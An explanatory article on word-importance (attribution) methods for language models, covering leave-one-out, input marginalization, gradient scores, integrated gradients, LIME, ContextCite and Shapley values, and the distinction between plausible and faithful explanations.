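# Do word-importance methods in language processing find the words people consider meaningful?

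## What it means for a word to matter to a model

Word-importance methods explain a single prediction of a language model. They give each word of the input a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the word contributed to the model's output. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap, which shows the original text with stronger colour behind the words that scored higher. Developers use heatmaps to find out what a model has learned from its training data, and users may use them to decide whether to trust an answer.

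A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might be given the sentence "The movie was boring but visually ok", an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024). The model labels it negative and the heatmap colours "boring", which is probably the word most readers would have picked. If the heatmap had coloured the full stop instead, a reader might conclude that either the method or the model was broken, but could not tell which from the heatmap alone. Researchers can measure whether the coloured words are the ones a reader would choose, but the two do not have to match. A heatmap is meant to describe the model, and the model may depend on something no reader would think of.

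### From words to a prediction

A text classifier is a function that takes a text and gives a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. In the notation of Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, the text is x = ⟨x₁, x₂, …, xₙ⟩. Each xᵢ is a token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The probability of label y is f(y | x), and the predicted label is the one with the highest probability:

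ŷ = argmax f(y | x), taken over all labels y.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted label, f(ŷ | x). A sentiment model that assigns 0.93 to "negative" and 0.07 to "positive" predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.93.

Since the model computes with numbers, it first replaces every token with a word embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple version of the full process, from tokens to label probabilities. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. The network merges the embeddings into one vector for the sentence and computes from it one score per label. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and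 dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive" become 0.88 and 0.12. Later models merge the embeddings quite differently, but classifiers still commonly end in a softmax. The probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier can't answer "none of these", and if there are only two labels, one of them gets at least 0.5 whatever the input.

Every step from the embeddings to the confidence is arithmetic, so we can calculate how quickly the confidence changes as any one number in an embedding changes. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each number. The further an entry is from zero, the more a small change to that number affects the confidence.

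### The tasks

Most of the experiments in this field use one of four tasks.

- In sentiment classification the model decides whether a text is positive or negative. SST-2 is the two-label version of the treebank that Socher and colleagues built from 11,855 film-review sentences, and IMDB is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, with 25,000 strongly positive or negative reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing.
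- In textual entailment the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The usual dataset is SNLI, the 570,152 pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) present in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.
- In reading comprehension the model answers a question about a passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a segment of the passage.
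- In visual question answering, the task that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out in *VQA*, the model receives an image and a question about it and returns an answer in words.

The instructions that Bowman and colleagues gave their writers illustrate the three entailment labels with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." Given this premise, "There are animals outdoors" must be true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false.

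For SQuAD the "label" is a stretch of text, so the model has one confidence for where the answer begins and another for where it ends. In the two question-answering tasks, Feng and colleagues removed words only from the question and left the passage or the picture whole.

### What people mark

Comparing a heatmap with human judgment requires a human rationale, which is the set of words a person marks as the evidence for a label. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added rationales to SNLI, a dataset of labelled sentence pairs. Annotators saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential for the label, and then wrote an explanation using those words. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and a hypothesis in which an adult walks away empty-handed, the rationale for "contradiction" is "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". People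 typically mark content words like these. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that 18% of the words in e-SNLI are highlighted, and that a large part of these are verbs, nouns and adjectives.

However, the annotators' instructions affect which words they mark. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets of this kind, reports that e-SNLI annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair, and at least one word in the premise for entailment. In a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. A heatmap that highlights a premise word in a neutral pair therefore cannot fully match the human annotations, even if the word is a sensible choice.

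The share of words that annotators mark as evidence also varies widely between datasets. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, give averages for three datasets. Annotators marked roughly a fifth of the tokens in e-SNLI (5.3 of 27.4), a fifteenth in a set of long film reviews (about 56 of 835) and half in a set of tweets (10 of 20.5). A human rationale is good evidence of what a person will offer in support of a label when asked. It is weaker evidence of how the person would have reached that label alone, since the e-SNLI annotators had already been given the label.

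### Plausibility and faithfulness

Matching human rationales and describing the model accurately are separate virtues of an explanation. In the opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished "plausibility", which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and complained that researchers kept conflating the two. They also admit that there is no settled account of what a model's reasoning process is, or of how to compare two of them. For word attributions, it is enough to use a narrower definition, in which an attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the prediction depends on.

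An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose one version of the film-review model relies on the word "boring", and another, through an accident of its training data, relies on the full stop at the end.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The model relies on "boring" and the heatmap colours "boring". | The model relies on the full stop and the heatmap colours "boring". |
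| Implausible | The model relies on the full stop and the heatmap colours the full stop. | The model relies on "boring" and the heatmap colours the full stop. |

The model that relies on a full stop is hypothetical, but real models have behaved similarly. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier, described by Ribeiro and colleagues, that told texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, largely by using words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A heatmap that highlights "Posting" looks absurd, but a developer needs to see it to know that the classifier relies on headers.

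A plausible but unfaithful heatmap does the most harm because nothing in it looks wrong. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from medical records. The explanation lists blood-cell counts and hormone levels, which a physician would have no reason to question, but the prediction actually depends on the weekday of the appointment.

People therefore cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject checking faithfulness against human-provided labels, because these reflect what people think the model should do. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), a study of how lay readers interpret coloured words, coloured the words at random, on the grounds that a score should reflect the model's reasoning and that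 this reasoning may make no sense.

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility is worth pursuing. Atanasova and colleagues accept that agreement with human rationales does not show that the scores explain the prediction, but they measure it anyway, on the assumption that users will find such explanations easier to follow. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical, treating plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation and its pursuit in AI as an ethical issue. Agarwal and colleagues think its value depends on the use. A student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and has little use for an account of how the model arrived at 120. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps both faithfulness and plausibility and adds utility, which is whether the explanation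 helps users do what they set out to do. For someone trying to find out what a model has learned, the 2020 paper's position seems right, because an attribution that misdescribes the model is of no use for that purpose, however natural it looks.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input on which a method is unfaithful. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Heatmaps also simplify by giving each word one number, which treats the words as separate contributions. In "not very good", for example, "not" matters because of the "good" that follows, which no single number for "not" can express.

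### Two questions in one

Asking whether word-importance methods find the words people consider meaningful therefore means asking both whether the method describes the model correctly and whether the model relies on the same words as people do. In the table, the heatmap looks right when both answers are yes and strange when only one is yes. When both are no, it can still look right because the two faults can hide each other.

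Feng and colleagues describe a model that hardly uses a word people need to understand a question. A SQuAD passage says that the Panthers football team used the practice facility at San Jose State, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model answers "Stanford University", with confidences of 0.90 and 0.89 for the beginning and end of the answer. Without "Broncos", a person cannot tell which team the question is about, but the model gives the same answer, with confidences of 0.92 and 0.88. A heatmap of the original question would leave "Broncos" uncoloured. The low score would be accurate, because the answer hardly depends on that word, though a reader might blame the method rather than the model.

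The method can also be at fault. Atanasova and colleagues ran several methods on the same tweet and model, and showed the scores as heatmaps below the human annotation. Some of the heatmaps contradict each other, and since only the method changed, the differences must come from the methods. The comparison does not show which of them is wrong, and they may not all be measuring quite the same thing, but a user who saw only one heatmap would not know that other methods give different results.

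A model can rely on the same words a person would mark, but for different reasons. In SNLI, certain hypothesis words are associated with certain labels. "Sleeping", for example, appears mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that a model with no access to the premise gets 67% of the labels right. In one pair from Bowman and colleagues, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". A person would mark "sleeping" because nobody inspects a uniform while asleep. A model without the premise could rely on the same word just because it usually appears in contradictions, and a faithful heatmap of that model would still look reasonable.

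### When confidence is a poor guide

Many attribution methods measure importance in units of the model's confidence, so flaws in the confidence also affect the importance scores. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with about 0.9 confidence should be correct. Feng and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that neural models tend to be overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their confidence suggests. One explanation is overfitting. Training rewards a model for putting probability on the correct label, so a model that already gets its training examples right can keep improving its score just by pushing those probabilities closer to one.

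Calibration is an average over a set of inputs, so a model may be well calibrated on ordinary sentences and poorly calibrated on other inputs. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as a sentence with most of its words deleted. Feng and colleagues point to a result from image classification, where pure noise sometimes triggers highly confident predictions. Text models do something similar. When Feng and colleagues cut a question down to the single word "did", one SQuAD model gave the same answer with higher confidence than it had for the full question.

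The obvious test of whether a word matters to a model is to remove it and run the model again, but the result can be hard to interpret because each removal makes the text less like the sentences the model learned from. If the model's confidence barely falls, the word may have been unimportant, or the confidence may no longer mean much for the remaining text.

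## Leave-one-out: scoring a word by removing it

To compute a leave-one-out score, one runs the model on the full text, removes a single word, runs the model again and records how far the confidence has fallen. If x₋ᵢ stands for the text without its i-th word, then

importance of word i = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x₋ᵢ).

Both terms use the label ŷ predicted for the full text. Suppose a model's confidence in "negative" is 0.93 for a review and 0.35 after "boring" is removed. The score of "boring" is 0.93 − 0.35 = 0.58, even though the model now predicts "positive". A score below zero means that confidence in ŷ rose when the word was removed.

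The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works for any classifier, including one with secret inner workings. However, the model must run once on the full text and once more for each word removed, so a 20-word sentence takes 21 runs and an 835-token film review takes 836. Feng and colleagues call this highly inefficient for longer sentences and use a gradient-based approximation instead.

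### From data tables to sentences

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a general version of leave-one-out in 2008, in *Explaining classifications for individual instances*. They defined the contribution of a feature, such as a patient's age, as the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction when that feature takes other values. They averaged over other values because a classifier that uses age usually can't run without one. Most language models can process a sentence with a word missing, so the word can simply be removed.

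The usual reference for language models is *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). They erased single numbers in word embeddings, units inside the network, and whole words. To test the erasure of whole words, they used the Stanford treebank of film reviews, which has five labels from very negative to very positive. They compared three networks that read a sentence word by word: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains), and an LSTM that reads in both directions.

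Their score differs from the formula above. It uses the correct label rather than the predicted one, and it measures a relative change. If S is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, the importance of a word is

(S without the word − S with the word) / S with the word,

averaged over the test examples that contain the word. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, but its tables follow this sign.)

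The highest-scoring words in the two-way LSTM were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). In the plain network they were "pathetic" (8.3), "dreadful" (6.2) and "brilliant" (5.6). Li and colleagues presume that the gates make LSTMs better at focusing on words that indicate sentiment. The division by S makes their explanation hard to judge, since S is close to zero when a model is nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.50 gives a score of 68, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.11 gives 3.3. A network that started out more confident would therefore get higher scores for the same falls.

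Negative scores were useful for finding errors. Removing "revelatory" from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" cut S by 90%. Removing "skip" from the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" cut it by 83%. Both words usually indicate the opposite label, and the model had not learned to discount them in these contexts.

Feng and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that the words leave-one-out selects closely match human perception. The paper's evidence is ranked word lists and a few heatmaps, with no human ratings. The lists show that sentiment words have the highest average scores across a test set, but not that the highest-scoring word in a given sentence is usually one a reader would pick.

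### Two words that make the same point

Leave-one-out can also give low scores to words that obviously matter. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a sentiment model reads "dull and tedious film", and someone removes one or both adjectives.

| Text | Confidence in "negative" | Fall from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| dull and tedious film | 0.95 | |
| and tedious film | 0.93 | 0.02 |
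| dull and film | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| and film | 0.40 | 0.55 |

"Dull" scores 0.02 and "tedious" scores 0.03, so a heatmap would leave both almost uncoloured. But the model no longer predicts "negative" when both are removed. Each word scores low because the other still supports the prediction. After "dull" is removed, removing "tedious" as well lowers the model's confidence by 0.53.

Both scores correctly measure the effect of removing a single word, but a low score doesn't mean the model doesn't use the word. Scores can also overstate a word's importance. When a prediction needs two words together, removing either one destroys it, so each is scored as if it caused the whole effect. Redundancy is probably the more common problem in reviews, which tend to state their verdict more than once.

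Removing words in groups would reveal their joint effect, but the number of groups grows quickly with sentence length. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and just over a million subsets. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label, and found that trying every combination was infeasible for longer texts. Instead, they trained a second model to choose the words by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The reward was one divided by the number of removed words if the label changed, and zero if it didn't, with an added penalty that encouraged the model to keep or drop neighbouring words together.

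Li and colleagues applied this search to hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, with separate ratings for rooms, service, location and value. The selected words were mostly sentiment phrases about the aspect being rated. For one of the two rating models, an LSTM, the search had to remove more words, and it sometimes removed passages about other aspects of the hotel. They attribute this to the rating model, although an imperfect search would produce the same result. Shapley values, which the next section covers, instead divide the joint effect between the words.

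### What to put in the gap

The formula does not specify how to take a word out. Researchers have used several removal operators:

- Deletion closes the gap, so the text gets shorter and words that were apart become neighbours. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves a perfectly normal "bad", but many other deletions leave broken grammar.
- An unknown token or a mask token keeps the position and hides the word. The unknown token normally stands for words outside the model's vocabulary, and the mask token marks a blank that a language model has to fill during training.
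- A zero vector replaces the word's embedding with zeros. Some experiments use the padding token instead, which normally fills up short inputs and has the number zero in the vocabulary.
- A substitute word keeps the sentence fluent, but adds a meaning of its own.

How a word is removed affects its score. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment model labels positive with a confidence of 0.979. When a padding token replaces the second comma, the confidence falls to 0.890. The comma therefore scores 0.089, which is hard to explain by its meaning. Kim and colleagues argue that the model is reacting to an out-of-distribution input, since neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

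The SQuAD model that received only the word "did", by contrast, stayed confident, so an unfamiliar input can distort a score in either direction.

Kim and colleagues didn't test the mask token because, they argued, it never appears in a classifier's task training and would certainly be unfamiliar input. They also didn't test plain deletion, the simplest operator.

### Averaging over likely substitutes

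Their own solution, input marginalization, fills the gap with many words in turn and averages the results. The substitutes come from BERT, a language model whose training included guessing hidden words from the text on both sides. If p(v | x₋ᵢ) is the probability that BERT gives to word v in the gap, and x with v at i is the text after the substitution, then the confidence without word i becomes

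f(ŷ | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(v | x₋ᵢ) · f(ŷ | x with v at i), summed over every word v in the vocabulary.

Likely substitutes therefore get more weight in the average than unlikely ones. In the example, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the confidence to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so this substitution lowers the average by about 0.001.

The final score is a difference in log-odds rather than in confidence. The log-odds of p are log₂(p / (1 − p)), a measure Kim and colleagues take from Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. Log-odds stretch the scale near zero and one, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as about 1.0, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.50 counts as 0.06.

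The full sum would require running the classifier more than 30,000 times for each input word, so Kim and colleagues skip any substitute with a probability below 0.00001. In *Double Trouble* (2021), Pham, Bui and colleagues repeated the experiments with only the ten most likely substitutes and reached the same conclusions. Those ten accounted for 81% of the probability on SST-2 and 90% on e-SNLI.

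Marginalization reduced the scores of words that carry no sentiment. On SST-2, words that people had rated neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 with the padding token. Unlike the padding token, marginalization also gave "bit" a negative score in reviews that the model had labelled negative because of the word "disappointing". Kim and colleagues explain that "bit" softens the criticism compared with possible replacements like "very".

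Deletion compares a word with its absence, while marginalization compares it with the words that usually appear in that position. Marginalization would not help with "dull and tedious film" either. A language model would probably fill the gap in "___ and tedious film" with "slow" or "long", and the confidence in "negative" would hardly change.

### Words that are easy to guess

The most likely word for a gap is often the original one. Pham and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". When "stepping" is hidden, BERT gives it a probability of 0.979, so the "average without the word" consists almost entirely of the original sentence. "Stone" has a probability of 0.976. In an e-SNLI premise about people who prepare hot air balloons for takeoff, "hot" has a probability of 0.9997 and "air" 0.988. Marginalization gives all four words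 scores near zero, although human annotators marked them as important.

The cause is in the formula. If BERT gives the original word a probability of q, only the remaining 1 − q goes to sentences that differ from the original, so the confidence cannot fall by more than 1 − q. For "stepping" the limit is 0.021 and for "hot" it is 0.0003, whatever the classifier does with these words. (Log-odds can enlarge such a difference when the confidence is close to one.)

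To confirm that the classifier had little effect on the example words' near-zero scores, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of its last layer with random numbers three times. The scores stayed near zero each time. Across SST-2, randomizing the weights changed the sign of marginalization scores in 62% of cases, compared with 71% for deletion. Marginalization therefore responds to the classifier in general, but less than deletion does.

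The problem affects many words. BERT guessed the hidden word correctly about 49% of the time on the film reviews and 60% on e-SNLI. When it was right, it gave the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, which limits the fall in confidence for a typical such word to between 0.14 and 0.19. So "stepping" and "hot" are extreme cases, and most guessable words can still get a modest score. Pham and colleagues point out that leaving the original word out of the average would not help much, because the other candidates are so unlikely that they make the sentence unnatural again.

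The near-zero scores are reasonable as a measure of how much information a word adds, since "hot" adds almost none when the rest of the sentence implies it. But a developer who wants to know which words a classifier responds to needs a different measure.

Pham and colleagues also measured how much plain deletion reduces the accuracy of BERT-based classifiers on three datasets. The third, MultiRC, is a set of questions about passages of around 300 tokens. The table shows the losses in percentage points.

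| Change to the input | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Some of this loss must come from the information that the deleted words carried, so the damage from unnatural text alone is probably smaller. The out-of-distribution problem that motivated marginalization therefore seems fairly mild for single words, at least for these classifiers, but it is a much more serious concern when many words are deleted at once. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that marginalization improves on deletion, including in a comparison with human annotations.

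### Models that write text

A chatbot has no fixed set of labels, so leave-one-out needs a different target. The usual choice is the response that the model has already written. A generative language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a prompt p and a response r of m tokens, adding up the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole response:

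log P(r | p) = log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + … + log P(rₘ | p, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁).

The importance of part i of the prompt is then log P(r | p) − log P(r | p₋ᵢ). The second term is computed by forced decoding, which feeds the original response to the model token by token after the changed prompt and records each token's probability. The response is kept fixed because a new one might use different words, leaving nothing to compare. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means that the removed part made the response about 2.7 times as likely.

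*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores single tokens this way and uses marginalization for the second term. A generative model reads from left to right, so its prediction for a gap ignores the words that follow. The paper corrects for this with Bayes' rule. Each candidate token's weight is proportional to its probability given the preceding words, multiplied by the probability of the rest of the prompt with that token in place. The same model computes all the probabilities, so the method doesn't need BERT.

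In tests by Shilpika and colleagues, most tokens that scored near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. Pham and colleagues criticised this pattern, but Shilpika and colleagues treat it as expected behaviour. They regard a near-zero token as suspicious only if many other tokens would also fit in its place. They found a large number of such tokens in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and take this as a sign of poor training.

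One of their prompts gives a short passage about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asks when it was launched. A small Llama model gave a garbled response that included the correct year, 1997. The model's vocabulary splits "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score because replacing it with "entence", as in "Sentence", would have made the response more likely. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model wrote a more coherent response. The non-word "Passentence" worked just as well. A reader asked to mark the important words would be unlikely to choose the label, but changing it affected the output. This is one case from a study of seven prompts and eight models, each with fewer than two billion parameters.

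Other researchers remove whole sentences. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, argue that single tokens are ambiguous out of context, whereas a sentence expresses a complete thought. Removing sentences also takes far fewer model runs than removing tokens. In their leave-one-out comparison, they mask each sentence of the prompt in turn and measure how far the log-probability of one chosen response sentence falls.

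This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. For these, Rezaee and colleagues train a smaller model to score how well a response fits a prompt. They can then remove a sentence from the prompt and see how the score changes. The resulting importance scores describe the commercial model only as far as the smaller one imitates it.

Both versions also have difficulty when a language model can answer from what it learned in training. A model that learned Cassini's launch date in training may still give "1997" a high probability after someone removes the date from the passage. The date would then score close to zero, even though it is the obvious source of the answer. This is the same problem as with "dull and tedious", except that the second source is inside the model, so changing the prompt cannot remove it.

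In one of their two tests, Rezaee and colleagues give the model a list of facts about a person and tell it to write a biography using only those facts. This instruction may help, but it cannot erase what the model has learned about a well-known person. A test with invented people would be safer, because the model could not have learned about them beforehand.

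## Gradient, sampling and Shapley scores

Leave-one-out requires a separate run of the model for every word. Gradients take much less computation, because one run of the model and one pass backwards through its calculations give the rates of change for all the embeddings. These rates can be used to estimate the effect of removing each word.

Write eᵢ for the embedding of word i and gᵢ for the part of the gradient that belongs to it. If the embedding changes by a small amount δ, the confidence changes by roughly gᵢ · δ. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, meaning that it treats the confidence as a straight line around the current input. Replacing the word with a zero vector changes its embedding by −eᵢ, so

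f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x with eᵢ set to zero) ≈ gᵢ · eᵢ.

The left-hand side is a leave-one-out score that removes a word by replacing it with the zero vector. The right-hand side is the gradient score, also known as gradient × input, which estimates the effect of zeroing a word rather than deleting it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) arrives at the same product by analogy with linear models. Analysts multiply each coefficient in a linear model by the value of its feature, and in a neural network the gradient takes the place of the coefficients. Some heatmaps show only the size of gᵢ, which measures how sensitive the confidence is to small changes in the embedding, not what the word contributes.

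### Saturation and curvature

The estimate is exact if the confidence changes linearly as the embedding shrinks to zero, and close if the gradient stays nearly constant along the way. But removing a word is a large step, and the confidence usually doesn't change linearly over it.

In an invented sentiment model with two labels, each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "negative" (using natural logarithms). One word, which adds 6, appears in two sentences.

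| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from the other words | −1 | −5 |
| Confidence with the word | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Confidence without it | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gradient score | 0.04 | 1.18 |

Removing the word has the same effect in both sentences, but the gradient scores differ by a factor of about 30. In sentence A, the confidence is so close to one that small changes to the embedding hardly affect it, a problem called saturation. In sentence B, the curve is steep at the starting point and flattens later, so a straight-line estimate gives a fall of 1.18, which is impossible for a probability.

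Using log-odds instead of confidence would fix this example, since the gradient score would then be 6 in both sentences. However, saturation can also happen inside a network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

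### Integrated gradients

The solution that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to average the gradient over a whole path instead of taking it at one point. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. If F is the model's output and xⱼ is one number in the embeddings, its score is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα.

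As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the actual text, and the integral is the average gradient along this path. A word's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding. In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

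Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the result because the scores must add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Completeness fixes the total but not the individual scores. The invented model has a confidence of 0.5 on a baseline of all zeros. Integrated gradients gives the word 0.59 in sentence A and 1.39 in sentence B, while the other words together get −0.10 and −1.16. The scores add up to 0.49 and 0.23, as completeness requires, but neither score for the word equals its leave-one-out score of 0.72. Integrated gradients divides the difference in confidence between the text and the baseline among the words, and does not estimate the effect of removing a word.

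The scores therefore depend on the baseline. A black picture is a natural choice for images. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They admit that all-zero embeddings are not a valid input for a text model. The points along the path are not valid either, because no word has an embedding halfway between zero and "boring".

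They used the method on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" in questions that need a number. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no answer, which is probably an accident of the training data.

DeepLIFT, another method from this period, also uses a baseline. It compares each unit's value in the network with its value on the baseline input and passes the differences back to the words. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

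### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't use gradients at all, so like leave-one-out it works for any classifier. It removes many words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure:

1. Represent the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. A zero will mean that the word is missing.
2. Make a large number of damaged copies. For each copy, pick at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
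3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the label.
4. Give each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting for more. To keep the explanation short, first choose a fixed number of words using the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero.
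6. Use the coefficients as the word scores.

The coefficients depend heavily on the weights, even when the model's outputs stay the same. Varying only the two adjectives in the earlier example, "dull and tedious film", gives four texts. The model's confidence is 0.95 with both adjectives, 0.93 with only "tedious", 0.92 with only "dull" and 0.40 with neither. If all four texts have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.27 for "dull" and 0.28 for "tedious". If the full text has a weight of 1, the texts with one adjective 0.5 and the text with neither 0.1, the coefficients fall to 0.12 and 0.13. As the weight of the text with neither approaches zero, they approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.02 and 0.03.

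A linear fit also can't represent the redundancy between the two words. With equal weights, it predicts a confidence of 1.08 for the full text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even near the original text, and they suggest reporting how well the linear explanation fits.

LIME revealed the newsgroup classifier's use of message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. After Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead.

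LIME's altered copies are much further from normal text than those of leave-one-out. Pham and colleagues note that LIME removes half the tokens on average and often leaves badly broken grammar. When they used BERT to fill the gaps, the scores did better in tests that retrain the classifier without the top-scoring words, but agreed no better with human annotations.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to chatbots, scoring the sentences of documents in a prompt. It removes random sets of sentences, measures the probability of the original response by forced decoding, and fits a lasso model to the log-odds of that probability. The coefficients show which sentences led to the response. Responses usually depend on only a few sentences, so the fit needs few runs. One example used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences, about a third of what leave-one-out would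 need. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adapts the procedure to single tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the context, and the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. However, the scores measure which text caused a response, not which text supports it, so a sentence that the model misreads still gets a high score.

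Long chains of reasoning are harder to explain because part of the prompt may affect an early step that then determines the conclusion. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticize methods that score only the prompt's direct effect on each generated token. Their method also scores how earlier generated tokens affect later ones and traces this influence back to the prompt.

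### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For text, the members are words and the earnings are the model's confidence. Start with all the words removed and put them back one at a time in some order. Each word gets credit for the change in confidence when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

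φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S return before word i.

In the "dull and tedious film" example, "and film" stays in place and the two adjectives can return in two orders.

| Order of return | Credit for "dull" | Credit for "tedious" |
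|---|---|---|
| "dull", then "tedious" | 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52 | 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 |
| "tedious", then "dull" | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.93 − 0.40 = 0.53 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The two values add up to 0.55, the full drop from 0.95 to 0.40. Leave-one-out counts only the case where the other adjective is present, so it leaves out the 0.52 and 0.53. When a prediction needs two words together, averaging gives each word half of the effect instead of all of it.

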